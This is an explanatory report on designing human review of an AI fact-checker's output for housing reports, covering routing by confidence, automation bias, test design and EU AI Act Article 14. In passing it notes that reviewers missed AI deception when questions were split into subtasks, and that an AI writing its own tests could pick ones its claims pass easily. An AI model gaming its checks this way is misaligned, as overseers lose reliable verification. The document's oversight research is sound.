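Unassisted raters in the study by Jain and colleagues checked about 25 sentences an hour, so one report would take about 96 minutes. The team could instead let an AI fact-checker judge the sentences it is confident about and send the rest to people. In that study, about 15% of the sentences went to people. At that rate, people would check six sentences per report, which would take 14 minutes.

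*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) tested this kind of routing on statements based on Wikipedia. GPT-4o, without web access, estimated the chance that each statement was true. In the first round, 1,501 people saw these estimates and made their own judgements. They did better than the AI only when its estimate was between 33% and 69%. Outside that range, they would have done better to follow the estimate, but they didn't, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information.

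In the second round, each participant worked under all five arrangements in the table. The times are averages over all statements, including those that no person saw.

| Arrangement | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People judge everything, no AI estimate | 68.9% | 48.3 seconds |
| People judge everything and see the AI's estimate | 72.3% | 44.6 seconds |
| People judge everything and see one of three broad estimates | 72.5% | 44.6 seconds |
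| AI decides confident cases, people judge the rest without its estimate | 74.7% | 16.0 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases, people judge the rest with its estimate | 74.9% | 20.0 seconds |

Routing more than halved the human time and raised accuracy, although the AI alone would have been right on 73.3% of the statements. This experiment and the one by Jain and colleagues therefore support routing for fact-checking. The evidence from other tasks is weaker. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, routing raised accuracy from the AI's 68.9% to only 69.3%, partly because the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. Before relying on its own fact-checker's confidence, the team should check how well that confidence separates right sentences from wrong ones.

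The main drawback is that nobody reviews the errors in high-confidence sentences. The team could have people check a random sample of these sentences to estimate how many errors get through. If 1% of the sentences are wrong, reviewers would have to check about 100 to find one error.

Routing by sentence also can't catch omissions, because a missing sentence has no confidence score. Someone still has to read each report as a whole and ask what it leaves out.

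### What comes first, and when the verdict appears

Before opening the report, the reviewer could read the council's question and list the few points an answer must cover, such as how firm the latest figures are. Checking the report against this list might reveal that the word "provisional" is missing. This would take a few minutes per report, and its benefit is untested.

The reviewer could then start with the section where a mistake would do the most harm. In the code-review experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, people found one of the two bugs less often when its file came last. This only weakly supports reordering a report, because position made no reliable difference for the other bug and prose can be harder to follow out of order.

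The fact-checker's verdict should appear only after the reviewer has recorded a judgement, if it appears at all. There is good evidence, including randomised experiments with large effects, that wrong verdicts mislead people. The evidence that delaying the verdict prevents this is weaker. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment on meals, designs that made people think first recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice, and they seem to have lowered accuracy when the advice was right.

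Hiding the AI's opinion probably does little harm to accuracy on the sentences that are routed to people. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, showing the AI's estimate on those cases raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance. Hiding it does more harm if a person has to judge every sentence, because the estimate raised accuracy from 68.9% to 72.3% in that setting. In that case, the team could reveal the AI's verdict after the reviewer answers and send disagreements to a colleague, though each one would need a second check.

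### How the reviewer reaches the evidence

The interface should show the relevant source passage beside each sentence, with a few surrounding lines and a link to the full document. A reviewer who sees "1,420" in the source next to "1,240" in the report can catch the error in seconds. The surrounding lines might also show that the figure is provisional. For the claim about social rent, the interface should display a message that no support was found, because showing the closest match could make the claim look supported.

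The evidence for this choice is promising but modest. Jain and colleagues found that quoted evidence raised accuracy on doubtful sentences without making people more likely to follow wrong verdicts, but the benefit disappeared among practised raters. Irons and colleagues found that passages saved time, but that people rejected more correct answers with passages than with the full article.

### Marks and the effort of objecting

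If the fact-checker marks suspicious sentences, the reviewer should read the text once before seeing the marks. The evidence for this order is weak and comes mainly from the small experiment by Tufano and colleagues, in which AI comments seem to have replaced much of the developers' own search. The second reading takes extra time, and the reviewer has to check every false mark.

Objecting to a sentence should take no more work than accepting it. The reviewer could click either "accept" or "doubt", and a colleague could correct the sentences marked "doubt", as Beck and colleagues propose. Their experiment weakly supports this design, since having to type a correction made people only slightly less willing to object.

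Pre-filled forms may create a similar imbalance. When Shi and colleagues split culture questions into subtasks, raters had no subtasks left to answer in 86.5% of sessions. They could finish by accepting what the model had written, but had to edit it if they disagreed. The study did not separately test the effect of this extra effort, so it can't show how much the imbalance mattered.

A "doubt" button moves work to the colleague who makes the corrections. If reviewers doubt 16% of correct sentences, as people shown passages did in the study by Irons and colleagues, reviewing a full report produces about six false alarms and, on average, less than one real error. Reviewing only six sentences per report produces about one false alarm.

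### Running the test

None of the experiments tested this combination, so the team should test it against their current display. They could randomly assign each reviewer to one display, which prevents habits learned on one from affecting the other. Alternatively, every reviewer could use both displays, with reports randomly assigned to each. This requires fewer reviewers, because comparing each person's results across the two displays removes much of the noise from differences in skill.

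Agarwal and colleagues used the second approach. Each participant judged eight statements under each of the five arrangements, in random order. The researchers then repeated the analysis using only the first arrangement each person saw, to check whether earlier arrangements had distorted the results. The housing team could do the same, but it should assign whole reports, not single sentences, to displays, because sentences in one report often share a source.

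The team also needs sentences with known errors. *Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) describes a useful method for testing an AI's judgement of chemistry results. The tester prepares a verified case and a copy in which exactly one fact differs. If the wording or length also changes, the tester can't tell what caused a different response. In a version for human reviewers, some would see the correct figure, "1,420 homes", and others would see "1,240 homes" in the same report. The team would count objections to the correct figure as false alarms and objections to the wrong one as catches.

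The planted errors should include substitutions, additions and omissions, with separate results for each. An omission leaves no wrong sentence to reject, so the interface needs a way for reviewers to flag missing content, and the team has to score omissions by section or by report.

Tests should also score catching an error separately from repairing it. In Lavinda's pilot, the AI identified a quantity in the wrong unit but kept a conclusion that depended on the mistake. A reviewer might likewise correct the number of homes but leave the percentage calculated from it unchanged.

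For each display, the team should report the catch rate, the false-alarm rate and the time per report. Suppose a new display raises the catch rate by 16 points and the false-alarm rate by 7 points. In 1,000 sentences, 20 of them wrong, reviewers would catch about three more errors and raise about 69 more false alarms. The team needs both numbers to judge whether the display is worthwhile, which it could be if a wrong figure might change a council's decision.

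### How many errors the test needs

The results of Shi and colleagues give a plausible size of difference to plan for: on the items the model got wrong, human accuracy was 36.7% without help and 20.6% with candidate answers. Suppose the team wants an 80% chance of detecting such a difference (80% power) and accepts a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. If all judgements are independent, the number of wrong sentences needed for each display is approximately:

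n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. The result is 7.84 × 0.396 ÷ 0.0259, or about 120 wrong sentences per display. If 2% of the AI's sentences are wrong, reviewers have to read about 6,000 natural sentences per display to encounter that many, which takes 240 hours at 25 sentences an hour.

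Detecting a smaller difference requires a much larger test. The second row starts from the same 36.7% but uses the 12.6-point fall that Shi and colleagues found among individual raters.

| Catch rates to tell apart | Wrong sentences per display | Natural sentences per display |
|---|---|---|
| 36.7% and 20.6% | 120 | 6,000 |
| 36.7% and 24.1% | 205 | 10,250 |
| 36.7% and 31.7% | About 1,400 | About 70,000 |

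Planting errors in the test material reduces how much reviewers have to read. If 10% of the sentences are wrong, reviewers encounter 120 errors in 1,200 sentences, which take 48 hours to review. But people tend to catch a larger share of errors when errors are common, so the measured catch rates would probably be higher than in everyday work. The comparison between displays may be more reliable than the rates themselves.

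The figure of 120 also assumes that the judgements are independent. If one careless reviewer judges 12 wrong sentences, all 12 results may be poor for the same reason. The usual correction multiplies the sample by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of wrong sentences per reviewer and ρ measures how alike one reviewer's results are. If m is 12 and ρ is 0.1, the multiplier is 2.1, so each display needs 252 judgements of wrong sentences, or 21 reviewers instead of 10.

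Using the same errors repeatedly causes a similar problem. Thirty reviewers who each judge the same four errors produce 120 judgements, but the result may depend on one unusually obvious error. The team therefore needs many different errors as well as enough reviewers, and its analysis should allow for both kinds of repetition, as Agarwal and colleagues did.

### Repeating the test

A display that helps reviewers at first can stop helping as they improve. This happened with quoted evidence in the study by Jain and colleagues. The full display, which included the AI's verdict and confidence, became harmful once raters had practice.

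A new model can also change which statements people should review. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that switching from GPT-4o to GPT-5.6 Sol with web search would reduce the share of statements sent to people from 45.5% to 13.9%, and the gain over letting the AI decide everything from 2.3 points to 0.4. They did not run a new experiment with people, so the estimate assumes that people would respond to the new model's confidence as they had to the old one's.

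The answer key also needs rechecking. The researchers examined 20 statements on which Sol disagreed with the database's labels and found that the label was wrong or ambiguous in 12.

The housing team could repeat the full test whenever it changes the model, and run a smaller one every few months to see whether experience has changed how reviewers use the display.

### When reviewers can't judge the work unaided

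The reviewers can look up the number of homes, but a later report might claim that new planning rules raised completions by 18%, which is harder to check. The software could split this claim into parts. The reviewers could then confirm that the city completed 1,200 homes in 2023 and 1,420 in 2024, a rise of about 18%. The split would also show them that they still need an expert to judge whether the rules caused the rise.

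*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* tested this approach on questions about which the AI had low confidence. GPT-5-mini divided each question into subtasks, answered them, and asked people to answer the subtasks on which its confidence was below 80%. It then combined all the answers into a final one. This raised accuracy by 10 points on factual search questions, 25 on questions about long texts and 18 on expert-level exam questions. Each figure is based on at most about 30 questions.

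There was no gain on tasks about detecting deception. The researchers suspect that the subtasks covered what a conversation was about rather than whether the AI was being deceptive. A reviewer can answer every subtask correctly and still miss a problem that none of them covers.

Small errors also add up. If a conclusion depends on ten parts and each is right 98% of the time after review, all ten are right only about 82% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. The model can then make another mistake when it combines the answers. The later version by Shi and colleagues lets the rater review the combined response, but the rater may not be able to judge it.

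Software can check some parts of the output without using the reviewer's time. It can confirm that a quotation matches its source, recalculate the 18% from the council's data, or run tests on a program. Its accuracy doesn't decline over a long review, but it checks only what someone has specified. If the 2023 count includes converted offices and the 2024 count doesn't, the software will confirm the percentage even though the comparison is misleading. An AI that writes both a claim and its test could also choose a test that the claim passes easily.

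A second AI model can also do some of the checking, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. Shi and colleagues found that the errors of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash overlapped more with each other than with people's errors. Someone who always knew which source to believe would have been right on 74.9% of the test items with the two models, and on 78% to 79% with one model and the human raters. People could therefore still supply correct answers that a second model did not, at least on tasks where their overall accuracy was close to the models'.

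Shi and colleagues have released the code for their rating platform. They propose using questions the AI gets confidently wrong to test two changes to the interface, showing evidence without a verdict and asking for the reviewer's answer first. They also suggest that overseeing systems beyond human ability may require evidence, tests or subtasks that people can verify, but their experiments did not involve such systems.

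Other researchers study the reviewer's whole job. Faas, Langer and Baum (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors who oversaw an AI learning assistant for three months, to see how the work changed and which parts an interface could improve. Eight tutors are too few to support general conclusions about catch rates, but three months is long enough to observe habits that a one-hour experiment would miss. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) proposes a framework in which oversight should also reduce the risks that human intervention creates. It distinguishes operators who monitor single outputs, experts who review borderline cases and developers who study the system over time. These three groups may need different displays.

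### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act will require some interfaces to address automation bias. Providers of high-risk AI systems will have to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires a system to enable its overseers "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. The system must also enable them to interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

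These requirements do not apply yet because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. It took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include some in education, asylum and criminal justice (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*), and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025). Ordinary housing reports would probably fall outside both groups.

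*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) warns that providers may treat the duty as a requirement to display a notice. It argues that the duty should instead require measures that make automation bias less likely. Vicente and Matute's experiments support this concern, since general warnings produced inconsistent results.

They also point out that Article 14 places this duty on the provider, although the organisation using the system controls the reviewers' workload and training. The Act separately requires that organisation to assign competent people, but a competent reviewer with too little time can still miss errors.

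Providers could also make a system express too much doubt. If it expresses doubt about everything, reviewers might reject more wrong outputs, but also more correct ones. Those false alarms would harm the organisation using the system and the people affected by its decisions.

Enforcement will be difficult because a regulator who sees a reviewer accept an AI's answer often can't tell whether the answer was right. A randomised test with known errors would give much better evidence, although Article 14 does not explicitly require one. Technical standards could fill in such details, and Laux and Ruschemeier want them to refer to current research on automation bias. By October 2026, only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers quality management.

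For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. Exceptions are possible for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. If both people see the AI's proposed match before they judge the images, they may make the same mistake.
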